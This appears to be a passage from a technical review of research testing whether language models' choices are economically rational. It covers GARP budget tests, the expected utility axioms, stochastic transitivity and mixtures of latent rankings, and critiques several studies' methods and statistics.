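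An easier check would use answers that Mazeika and colleagues already have. They found that larger models have similar utilities, so they could score each model's open answers against another model's utilities. If GPT-4o's utilities predicted Llama 3.3 70B's answers as well as Llama's own did, the score would mostly reflect a ranking that the two models share, which could come from the paintings' fame or from common training data. If Llama's own utilities did clearly better, that would be good evidence that its particular preferences carry over from forced choices to open questions. This baseline is more demanding than random picking, because few models that know something about art would choose among these paintings at random.

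### Whether such answers count as maximising utility

The overview figure in the conference version contrasts the view that AIs passively follow instructions with the researchers' finding that "AI outputs are shaped by utility maximization". Critics objected to this wording in online discussions of the paper. They accepted that the models answered simple questions fairly consistently, as a utility maximiser would, but denied that consistent answers amount to maximising utility. They saw an open question as another way of asking what a model prefers, so when its answer matches the forced choices, this shows that the two ways of asking agree. Some granted that this agreement was better evidence than forced choices alone.

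The critics also pointed out that no painting is at risk, and that a model can presumably tell. The question reads like a questionnaire item, whereas people dealing with a real fire give long, messy accounts of it. People's stated preferences often differ from how they act, and the critics saw no reason to expect language models to be different. They wanted to see a model act in line with the utilities fitted to its forced-choice answers, in varied settings and with at least some real consequences.

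Defenders of the paper replied that a language model can only act by producing text, so making it an agent means asking it what to do, as the open questions do. One of the researchers similarly argued that what a model says is in effect what it does. He considered the experiment a valid first test of whether models use their utilities to make decisions, and thought researchers could study a model's decisions even if it didn't believe the scenario was real. Another defender thought 60% was impressive for open answers given without prior reasoning, and doubted that most sentient beings would do as well.

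The defenders are right that text can be an action, as when a coding assistant deletes a file by writing a command. But naming a painting in answer to a hypothetical question doesn't save it, and the model may treat the two cases differently. Researchers can give models real tasks to find out whether the same utilities predict both. The comparison with other sentient beings is hard to assess without knowing how long the lists were, since 60% would not be remarkable on short lists.

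The dispute is partly about what "maximise" means. If an agent maximises utility whenever its choices match a utility function, the score is a direct, if noisy, measure of how often a model does so. Mazeika and colleagues define expected utility maximisers more strictly, as agents that "attempt to maximize their expected utility". Such an agent should take account of what its choice will achieve. Suppose the question adds that firefighters have already carried the model's favourite painting to safety. Naming that painting would achieve nothing, so a maximiser should name its next favourite. Current models would probably manage this easy case, but the published score doesn't test it, because it only checks whether the model names its favourite.

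## Testing choices against the axioms of economic rationality

Held-out accuracy and the utility maximisation score both depend on fitted utilities. When a model scores badly, its choices may not follow its preferences, or the fitted function may describe those preferences poorly. Economists can test choices without fitting a utility function by using the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which requires only a record of what someone buys on a limited budget at different prices.

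### Contradictory purchases

When someone buys a basket of goods, economists infer that she likes it at least as much as any other basket she could have bought with the same money. If another basket would have cost less, they infer that she strictly prefers her own, because she could have had the cheaper basket plus something extra. These inferences can be chained together. If she buys x when she could afford y, and y when she could afford z, then x is at least as good for her as z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions between these inferences, so if a chain of purchases implies that x is at least as good as y, she must never buy y when x would have cost less.

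Suppose a model has 10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each time, the basket it buys costs the full 10, while the other basket would have cost only 4 + 4 = 8. The model's purchases violate GARP because it chose each basket over the other when the other was cheaper.

No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can fit these purchases. At the first prices, the model could have bought 6 apples and 2 pears, so U(2, 4) ≥ U(6, 2) > U(4, 2). At the second prices, it could have bought 2 apples and 6 pears, so U(4, 2) ≥ U(2, 6) > U(2, 4), which contradicts the first inequality.

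Afriat's theorem (1967) gives the converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, then there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every one of those purchases maximises. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that once a model's purchases pass, no further test of the same data can therefore show that they are irrational in this sense. Without the requirement that the function be increasing, any set of purchases would pass, because a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets would maximise her utility whatever she bought.

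GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and most people fail it. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) tested 154 people's choices from 50 budgets each, and only 20 people passed. Economists therefore also measure the size of the violations, most often with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

To compute the index, we shrink each budget to a fraction e of what the model spent and treat a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than this reduced budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example, each rejected basket cost 8 and the model spent 10. At e = 0.9, the reduced budget is 9, so both baskets would still leave money to spare and the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, the reduced budget is exactly 8, so neither basket would leave money to spare and the model could be indifferent between them. The contradiction returns at any e above 0.8,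 so the index is 0.8. On the interpretation in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), the model wastes up to 20% of its budget through inconsistent choices.

The index depends only on the worst contradiction, so a model that made the fruit mistake once in 25 choices would score 0.8, the same as a model that made it ten times.

### Budget tests on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test on a language model. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time, to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. Each run had 25 decisions. There were four kinds of task, in which the goods were two risky assets (risk), rewards today and in a month (time), payments to the decision maker and to a stranger (social), or meat and tomatoes (food). They did 100 runs of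 each kind and gave the same tasks to 347 people, whom they randomly assigned to the basic version or one of two variations.

The table shows average CCEI scores. The "reworded prices" condition used "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which leaves the budgets unchanged. In the "11 options" condition, the model chose from a list of 11 allocations instead of naming its own.

| Goods | People, basic version | GPT-3.5, basic version | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
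|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the basic version, between 81 and 95 of GPT-3.5's 100 runs in each domain had no GARP violations. Passing by chance was unlikely, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who divided their points at random violated GARP. GPT-3.5 was also more reliable than people at buying less of a good when its relative price rose.

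It's less clear that GPT-3.5 was expressing preferences about the goods. A shopper who always spent half her points on each good would score a perfect 1, because her purchases would maximise the product of the two quantities. GPT-3.5 did something slightly more elaborate. At the parameters Chen and colleagues estimate, it would spend about two thirds of its points on a good that cost half as much as the other. But those parameters are nearly the same in all four domains, while the human ones differ a good deal. GPT-3.5 traded off meat against tomatoes in almost the same way as its own payment against a stranger's. This looks more like a single rule for dividing points than a set of preferences about the goods.

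When the prices were reworded, the correlation between relative price and relative quantity shrank from −0.984 to −0.053 for risky assets and became positive for social choices. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 falls back on an even split when the wording is unfamiliar. But an even split on every budget would satisfy GARP, so the model must have been switching between rules. The lower scores with 11 options may be partly due to the coarseness of the list, since even a shopper with a sensible utility function can violate GARP when choosing from one. But people's scores fell by less with the same lists.

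GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models 25 budget decisions in each of two domains. All four were more consistent than simulated random shoppers. GPT and DeepSeek were also more consistent than people, while Llama and Qwen were roughly in the human range. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts GARP to moral questions by repeating the same survey with different but overlapping sets of permitted answers. Roles in the prompt may also affect consistency. Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 to act as a person of a certain age, sex or education did not change its consistency, but Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which professional roles such as "economist" reduced it substantially.

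More recent work uses menus instead of budgets. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, twelve models choose between assets with stated expected returns and standard deviations. The paper reports near-perfect transitivity, and the models reliably avoid assets with both a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation. They do less well on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change how strongly a model prefers one of the original two to the other. Adding a third asset that no one should want changed the strength of this preference, but the order of the original two mostly stayed the same. A model's ranking can therefore be stable even when the distances between its fitted utilities depend on which other options are offered.

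### Reasoning models and the axioms of expected utility

A model can pass GARP without maximising expected utility, which places further requirements on choices between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests four axioms that together guarantee an expected utility function: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. It most closely examines small open-weight models, including Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1. It compares models that write out their reasoning before answering with models that answer immediately.

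The completeness test presents each question, such as a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, twice with the options swapped, and allows the answer "Indifferent". A model fails if its choice changes with the order or if it declares the options incomparable. The transitivity test covers all three pairs from a set of three options, for instance lying to save a life, telling the truth even though someone dies, and keeping silent even though someone dies.

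Continuity requires that some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is as good as an outcome ranked between them. The researchers ask the model to choose between a certain $20 and a gamble that gives either $30 or $10, and they raise the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model switches only once, from the $20 to the gamble. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into both options leaves the preference unchanged. If a model prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when it otherwise gets $10 in both cases.

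Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues write that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and they exclude these models from most of their later analysis of preferences. GPT-4o's 92% held-out accuracy in *Utility Engineering* seems to conflict with this, but GPT-4o is a much larger model. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders of the options, whereas Tak and colleagues count an answer that changes with the order as a failure.

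Better compliance with the axioms doesn't necessarily mean more coherent preferences. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the tests measure how well it pursues a goal it has been given. The right answers then follow from arithmetic, which reasoning models do better. A separate experiment is more informative because its prompts set no goal. Models chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble worth 5% to 15% more or less on average. Models without reasoning often gambled at about the same rate whichever option was worth more. With reasoning, they switched sharply to the gamble once its average payoff exceeded the sure sum.

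A model's written reasoning doesn't always explain its answer. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that as an AI it had no preferences and could not receive money, concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. A test of the axioms would count this answer as consistent, even though it contradicts the model's stated conclusion.

Tak and colleagues also changed their models' preferences without fine-tuning, by prompting them to act out an emotion or by adding a vector for that emotion to their hidden states. Prompting Qwen3-4B to be fearful made it refuse almost every gamble, yet emotional prompts lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly. Preferences can therefore change a lot while coherence changes little, which makes sense here because always refusing to gamble is a very consistent policy.

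### Penalising incoherence in training

Andrews proposes using such axioms to evaluate models and also to train them. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers, calculate how badly they violate an axiom, and add the result to whatever the training already minimises. Nobody has to label a correct answer, because the test compares the model's choices only with one another. For budget choices the penalty is

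penalty = 1 − CCEI

which comes to 0.2 for the model that bought apples and pears. Andrews suggests varying the setting, from groceries to retirement savings, and giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since it's unclear why an imaginary nurse and an imaginary banker should have the same preferences.

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Andrews claimed that this penalty is zero exactly when the choices fit a utility function. The August version corrects this, since the penalty can also be zero when the choices violate GARP. Suppose the model has 14 to spend at the second prices instead of 10, and buys 6 apples and 2 pears. At the first prices this basket would have cost exactly 10, the whole budget, so the model's choice of 2 apples and 4 pears there implied that they were at least as good. But at the second prices 2 apples and 4 pears would have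 cost only 8, so the model has violated GARP. Shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the exact tie and with it the contradiction, so the index is 1 and the penalty is zero. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions and each choice uses up its budget and depends only on its own prices and income.

A similar penalty applies to probabilities. If a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain, an opponent can bet against both at those odds and profit whether or not it rains. The penalty is the opponent's guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is 0.1 in this case.

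A third penalty covers beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model can buy payouts for rain at 2 each and payouts for dry weather at 1 each. With 10 to spend, it buys 4 for rain and 2 for dry weather. A cautious buyer could reasonably do this if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. Later, with 30 to spend and the prices reversed, the model buys 6 for rain and 12 for dry weather, which would require a cautious buyer to think dry weather at least twice as likely as rain. The choices satisfy GARP, because the model could not have afforded the larger purchase the first time, but no single set of probabilities and cautious utility function fits both. Andrews writes that nobody appears to have tested language models for this kind of inconsistency. The closest result may come from Tak and colleagues, who found that the models they tested nearly always preferred to bet on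 red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls than from one with an unspecified mix. A buyer could reasonably do that if it suspected the second urn held fewer red balls. To show an inconsistency, researchers would also have to offer the bet on black.

Andrews's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. Aguiar and Kashaev object that such a penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that the CCEI is very sensitive to how researchers design the choices. Another problem is that the index depends on the worst contradiction, so repairing smaller ones would not reduce the penalty.

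Their own experiment avoids the penalty. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, which forecasts time series and is not a language model, on the purchases of simulated shoppers who all satisfied GARP. They then used it to predict the choices of the 154 real people. Its errors were 31% lower than the original model's for the next choice and 17–18% lower over 5 to 15 choices. Data from consistent shoppers can therefore help to forecast inconsistent ones, but this isn't evidence that a model becomes more consistent in its own choices. Some of the gain may also come from training on thousands of budgets rather than from the shoppers' consistency with GARP.

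Andrews warns that coherence is not enough for good behaviour. A model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. It could also bring the budget penalty to zero by always spending everything on the first good in the list. He therefore presents the penalties as a supplement to other training signals, which have to shape what the model believes and values.

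Andrews's penalty would train a model to be coherent without specifying its preferences, whereas preference rewriting trains a model towards particular preferences without directly training it to be coherent. Researchers could use the penalty to measure which preferences a model develops when nobody has chosen them, and to test whether coherence learned on budgets carries over to other choices, such as pairwise comparisons between outcomes.

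The training problems would need careful design. The experiments by Chen and colleagues involve only two goods, and with two goods any longer cycle of preferences contains a direct contradiction between two choices, so the experiments provide little evidence about chains of three or more. Adding goods can make GARP less demanding, although Andrews expects it to be more demanding in richer settings. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, randomly chosen baskets almost always pass once there are enough goods. Suppose half of all prices double and the other half fall by half, and a shopper spends the same total before and after, spread evenly over the goods. Each basket would cost 25% more at the other set of prices, since the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25. She can't afford either basket at the other's prices, so the two choices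 can't contradict each other. For a harder test, researchers need many more budgets, or budgets designed so that baskets chosen under one are affordable under another.

### Training that allows cycles

Some training methods do not assume that preferences are transitive. The Bradley–Terry reward models used in ordinary RLHF cannot represent cycles, because they give each answer a single score. But the majority preferences of a group can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are transitive. If three raters rank answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Newer methods treat training as a game between two models and look for a mixture of answers that no rival beats in more than half of comparisons. For these three raters, that mixture gives each answer a third of the time.

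Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that no study has run GARP tests on models trained with such objectives, so the effect on a model's own choices is unknown. These models might well pass, because the cycles are in the raters' votes about answers, and a model could learn to mix its answers to disputed questions while still spending a budget consistently. But a model that learned to mix more generally, switching at random between several rules for dividing its money, would probably fail even though each rule would pass on its own. Rawat also cautions that the test results vary with the prompt, the model version and the type of choice, and treats them as diagnostics of a particular trained system. A comparison would therefore need to start from one base model, train it with and without the transitive reward model, and give both versions the same budgets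 in the same words.

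## Testing whether one ranking describes a model's choices

A budget test needs only one choice from each budget, and any contradiction between those choices is evidence against utility maximisation. Pairwise comparisons are harder to judge, because a language model asked the same question 20 times will often give both answers. If it picks x over y 63% of the time, a Thurstonian fit treats the other 37% as noise around a single ranking. Those answers might instead come from a second ranking that the model sometimes follows, or from something specific to that pair that no ranking captures. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because it only measures whether the majority answer agrees with the fitted order.

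### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. Researchers distinguish three conditions on its choices between x and z:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: it picks x at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: it picks x at least as often as the winner of the closer of the other two comparisons.
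- Strong stochastic transitivity: it picks x at least as often as the winner of the more lopsided one.

If the model picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, the weak condition requires at least 50% for x over z, the moderate condition 60% and the strong condition 80%. The weak condition is ordinary transitivity applied to majority choices, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out. The strong condition makes sense if every outcome is equally noisy, because the utility gap between x and z is larger than either of the other two gaps, so the choice between them should be at least as clear. The standard Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy the strong condition, according to *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that statisticians can estimate a full set of choice probabilities well under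 the strong condition but not under the other two.

The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use gives each outcome its own variance, and it can violate the strong condition. Let x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 9, 0.5 and 0.5. Then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ(1/√9.5) = 63%

P(y ≻ z) = Φ(1/√1) = 84%

P(x ≻ z) = Φ(2/√9.5) = 74%

The strong condition requires the agent to choose x over z at least 84% of the time. The agent's majority answers always follow a single ranking, so its held-out accuracy would be 100%. It fails the condition only because the value it places on x varies so much between occasions.

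The same model can never violate the moderate condition. Let m be the smaller of the two numbers inside Φ for x over y and y over z. Each difference in means is then at least m times its own denominator, and adding the two differences gives

μx − μz ≥ m(√(σx² + σy²) + √(σy² + σz²)) ≥ m√(σx² + σz²)

So the agent picks x over z with probability at least Φ(m), which is what the moderate condition requires.

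This guarantee depends on the normal distribution. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) gives the example of four dice. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has only 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two times in three. Rolling the dice and picking the highest is a random utility model, in which an agent draws a random value for each option and chooses the largest. So random utility models in general don't guarantee even weak transitivity, although those with independent and identically distributed noise do.

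### Inconsistency in seven open-weight models

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young, is the most direct challenge to the idea that one ranking describes a model's choices. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four lists of 50 items. One list came from Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decided whom a runaway self-driving car should hit, and the models chose which of two people should be sacrificed. On the other lists, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The models compared all 1,225 pairs on each list several times, in four wordings and both orders.

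To measure inconsistency, Chawla and colleagues first rank the items by how often each wins on average. For three items i, j and k in that order, they calculate how far the choice between i and k falls short of the strong condition:

deficit = max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0)

Here p_ij is the share of answers that favour i over j. The example with unequal variances has a deficit of 0.10. The deficit is averaged over all 19,600 sets of three items.

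Even a perfectly consistent agent would show some deficit, because shares based on a limited number of answers are inexact. The researchers therefore simulate an agent with one ranking. They fit a curve in which the probability of choosing an item rises with how far its average win rate exceeds the other item's. They use it to generate 1,000 artificial datasets with the same number of answers as the real data, and check how often the simulated deficit is at least as large as the real one.

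On the Moral Machine items, gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, had large deficits more often than the simulated agent. In one case it would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers repeated the analysis within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, to rule out effects of either. The model's average deficit still exceeded the simulated agent's, by 0.026 in the median combination. They report such controls for 27 model-list pairs, and in all 27 the model's average deficit was larger in every combination. The excess ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on Moral Machine.

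The researchers conclude that no single ordering can explain these choices under any model with independent and identically distributed noise. They also write that all random utility models satisfy the strong condition, and they give the Thurstonian fit by Mazeika and colleagues as an example. But that fit allows unequal variances, so its noise is not identically distributed and their test doesn't cover it. In the simulation, equal gaps between items must give equal probabilities, but in the unequal-variance example a gap of 1 gives 63% for one pair and 84% for another. An agent with one ranking and unequal variances could therefore fail the test.

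However, if the cycle involving the athlete reflects the language model's true probabilities, it violates weak transitivity, and no choice of variances could reproduce it. To refute the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues used, the researchers would need to show that such cycles, or violations of moderate transitivity, are more common than sampling error could explain. The researchers' table of controls covers only strong transitivity and a product rule that Bradley–Terry models satisfy.

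The control for labels also looks weak. The researchers label the options with random letters instead of "A" and "B", but their published algorithm draws the letters once for each pair and keeps them through every wording, order and repetition. Suppose a model finds three jokes equally funny but favours letters early in the alphabet. If the labels are B for joke 1 and T for joke 2, then D for joke 2 and M for joke 3, then C for joke 3 and R for joke 1, the model will choose joke 1 over joke 2, joke 2 over joke 3, and joke 3 over joke 1. This cycle would appear in all eight combinations of wording and order, just as a real inconsistency would. The researchers mention that they could repeat the test within fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order. Drawing new letters for every question would show whether the labels cause the cycles.

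### Adding more rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several rankings, each consistent on its own, and that mixing them makes its choices inconsistent. They call this view a "parliament of thoughts". Models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from annotators who may also disagree. Majority votes in such groups can form cycles.

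Their statistical model has up to five rankings. For each question, the language model picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then either tosses a fair coin, with probability αₖ, or follows a Bradley–Terry model with the scores that belong to that ranking:

P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)Bₖ(i, j)]

Bₖ(i, j) is the Bradley–Terry probability under ranking k. The coin toss allows for models that say they are choosing at random. To summarise a fit, the researchers calculate an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings have equal weight and about 1.4 if their weights are 90% and 10%.

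The table shows this number beside the excess deficit for two of the lists. The researchers report no excess for Qwen 3.6 35B on isotopes, and they flag that model's isotope fit and the Moral Machine fit for Qwen 2.5 14B as unreliable.

| Model | Moral Machine: excess deficit | Moral Machine: rankings | Isotopes: excess deficit | Isotopes: rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078 | 4.89 | 0.021 | 4.08 |
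| gpt-oss-20b | 0.026 | 3.86 | 0.019 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086 | 1.93 | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092 | 2.43 | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039 | 2.81 | 0.055 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086 | 2.85 | – | 2.97 |

The number of rankings is only weakly related to the amount of inconsistency, though we would expect the two to rise together if mixed rankings were the cause. OLMo 3 7B has the largest excess on isotopes but only one ranking. Across all four lists, eight of the 28 fits produced a single ranking, although the earlier test had rejected a single ranking for those models too. The researchers suggest that a model with no knowledge of half-lives defaults to one uninformative ranking. That might explain why the fit finds only one ranking, but not why the model's choices are inconsistent.

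Adding rankings can always improve the fit to data already seen, so the researchers also tested how well the mixture predicted unseen answers. They split the pairs into five groups, hid all the answers for one group at a time, and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest on Moral Machine and isotopes and small or absent on jokes and cities. The researchers show the gains only in a plot and give no overall figure. They explain the pattern by saying the models had close to one ranking on jokes and cities, but their own results give more than one for five of the seven models on jokes, and up to 4.86 on cities.

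Better prediction is stronger evidence than the inconsistency test, because random letters attached to one pair can't help to predict another. But the comparison again leaves out a single ranking with unequal variances, which is a serious alternative explanation. For example, two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third among the 50 cities by population, while the dominant ranking puts it 41st. A Thurstonian model could describe much the same answers by giving Denver a large variance. If the model switches between rankings, it should pick Denver about 41% of the time against any city that normally ranks between those two positions, whereas if Denver has a large variance, it should win more often against smaller cities than against larger ones.

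Some of the rankings may also reflect differences between people or between prompts. When the researchers fitted the mixture to Moral Machine answers from many different people, one ranking that protects children and pregnant women had a weight of 59%, and another that protects doctors and executives had 26%. For the language models, the researchers pooled answers to several different prompts before fitting, and half of those prompts gave the model a role such as professional comedian. The researchers acknowledge that they have not independently confirmed the rankings, and they propose looking for them in models' written reasoning or internal activations.

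### Ranking seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the weak condition directly. It used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral values: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's physical well-being, and care for their emotional well-being. Each principle had one-sentence descriptions of someone violating it, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a student copying a classmate's exam. The models had to say which of two violations was worse. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of 21 choices.

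The researchers didn't sample any answers. They read off the probabilities that a model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next piece of text, which removes sampling error but also meant testing the models without reasoning. They then checked each set of choices in three ways:

- The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair, which amounts to weak stochastic transitivity.
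- The high certainty model requires it to follow that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- The general random utility model allows any number of rankings, and requires only that the probabilities could result from picking one of them at random for each choice.

The table gives the number of sets, out of 12, that passed.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | General random utility |
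|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

No model passed any of the tests on all 12 sets. But 36 passes out of 60 is far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of possible preference patterns over 21 pairs form a ranking. Some failures were narrow. For example, GPT-5.2 failed the weak test on two sets, each time because of a single cycle among authority, emotional care and loyalty.

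Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. At one severity level, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed, as we would expect if the model mostly chose by position. If every pair listed its principles in the order of one fixed sequence, a model that always answered "1" would pass all three tests in both the original and reversed orders, with opposite rankings. Some of the 36 passes may therefore reflect position more than any view about morality.

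The general random utility test checks whether any mixture of rankings can fit a set of choices exactly. The mixture in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* is a special case, so it can't exactly fit a set that fails the test. Wasson and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that models sample from several rankings. But a model can fail the test because of a tiny discrepancy. If a model picks x over y 99.9% of the time and y over z 99.9% of the time, at most 0.2% of its rankings can place z above x. To pass, it must therefore pick x over z at least 99.8% of the time, and a model that did so 97% of the time would fail. Llama 4 and GPT-5.2 both had sets of choices that passed the high certainty test, and so followed one ranking closely, but failed the general test. Measuring how far each set was from passing would be more useful than counting how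 many passed.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, all the models except Llama 4 passed both the weak and the general random utility tests. These four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini had not passed the general test on any individual set, and for DeepSeek and Grok the average ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. GPT-5.2's average ranking matched its ranking at one severity level, in both orders. Averaging can turn failures into a pass on either test, but it can turn passes into a failure only on the weak test. For example, if the probabilities for x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another, each set has a ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

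Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an artefact of aggregation. That seems right for averages over severity levels, which combine judgements about different acts. Averaging over the two orders is easier to defend, because it cancels most of any bias towards one position. The researchers report only the average of all 12 sets, so it isn't clear how many of the models' rankings would remain if they averaged over order alone. They have published the probabilities, so others could check this.

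### One dollar value for each item

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested the consistency of these differences, measured in dollars. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a person's preferences, such as someone who mainly wants a short trip but still cares about price. The models answered questions on that person's behalf about flights, apartments or hotels.

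Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. The answers should agree if each item has one dollar value and an offer is worth that value minus the price. Suppose a model's answers to the first kind of question are $300 for hotel A and $200 for hotel B. If A costs $150 and B costs $120, A is the better deal by $70, so B should have to be $70 cheaper. An answer of $40 would be inconsistent with the first two answers.

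Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and found the dollar values that best fitted the average answers. They analysed nine combinations of item type and personal description for each model. Five models gave significantly inconsistent answers in all nine combinations, and Qwen 3.6 27B did in four. After fitting, the typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels. Part of that difference may come from the design, because the fit could adjust only three values for hotels, compared with 19 for flights and 21 for apartments.

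Answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2–13%. The researchers also divided a change in apartment size or travel time into two steps. The sum of the models' answers for the steps differed from their direct answer for the whole change by 0.5–8% of the price on average. With 16 steps the gap was 11–36%, perhaps partly because rounding errors add up.

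These results show that the models' dollar amounts are inconsistent, but the models could still have a consistent ranking. For example, if a model's answers put B $50 above A, C $50 above B, and C only $60 above A, the ranking is consistent but the amounts are not. The test also assumes that a dollar always matters equally, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. The models were estimating what another person would pay, from a description that left out facts such as income, so the answers don't measure the models' own preferences. People's stated willingness to pay also depends on how the question is worded, and Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions for comparison. Their study is more relevant to the expected utility tests by Mazeika and colleagues, which rely on distances between fitted utilities, because distances obtained from one kind of question may not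 carry over to another.

### Inconsistency behind a high held-out accuracy

GPT-4o could still make many inconsistent choices with a held-out accuracy of 92%. If the fitted ranking mispredicts about 8% of all 124,750 pairs, it is wrong on about 10,000 of them. A cycle rate of 2.5% would mean roughly half a million cycles among the 20.7 million sets of three outcomes. Some of these inconsistencies must be sampling error in choices between outcomes of similar value, but the rates alone don't show how many.

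A test may find few cycles because it has too little data to detect them, so finding few is not positive evidence for a single ranking. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts from the assumption that transitivity is violated and rejects it only if the data rule it out. With 20 answers per pair, a test at the 5% level would require the top item in every set of three to beat the bottom one at least 15 times out of 20. Outcomes that are close together in a list of 500 would often fail this requirement. The test also needs data on every pair, which Mazeika and colleagues did not collect.

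A model with high accuracy could still have a second ranking that contradicts the first. For example, a model could follow one ranking 90% of the time and its exact reverse the other 10%. Its majority answers would nearly always follow the main ranking, so held-out accuracy would be close to 100% and cycles would be very rare. Its average confidence would be 90%, almost the same as GPT-4o's. But when comparing outcomes far apart in the main ranking, it would still choose the lower one 10% of the time, such as an asteroid impact over a kayak, whereas a model with one noisy ranking would almost never do so. A second ranking that differed from the first on only a few topics would be harder to notice.

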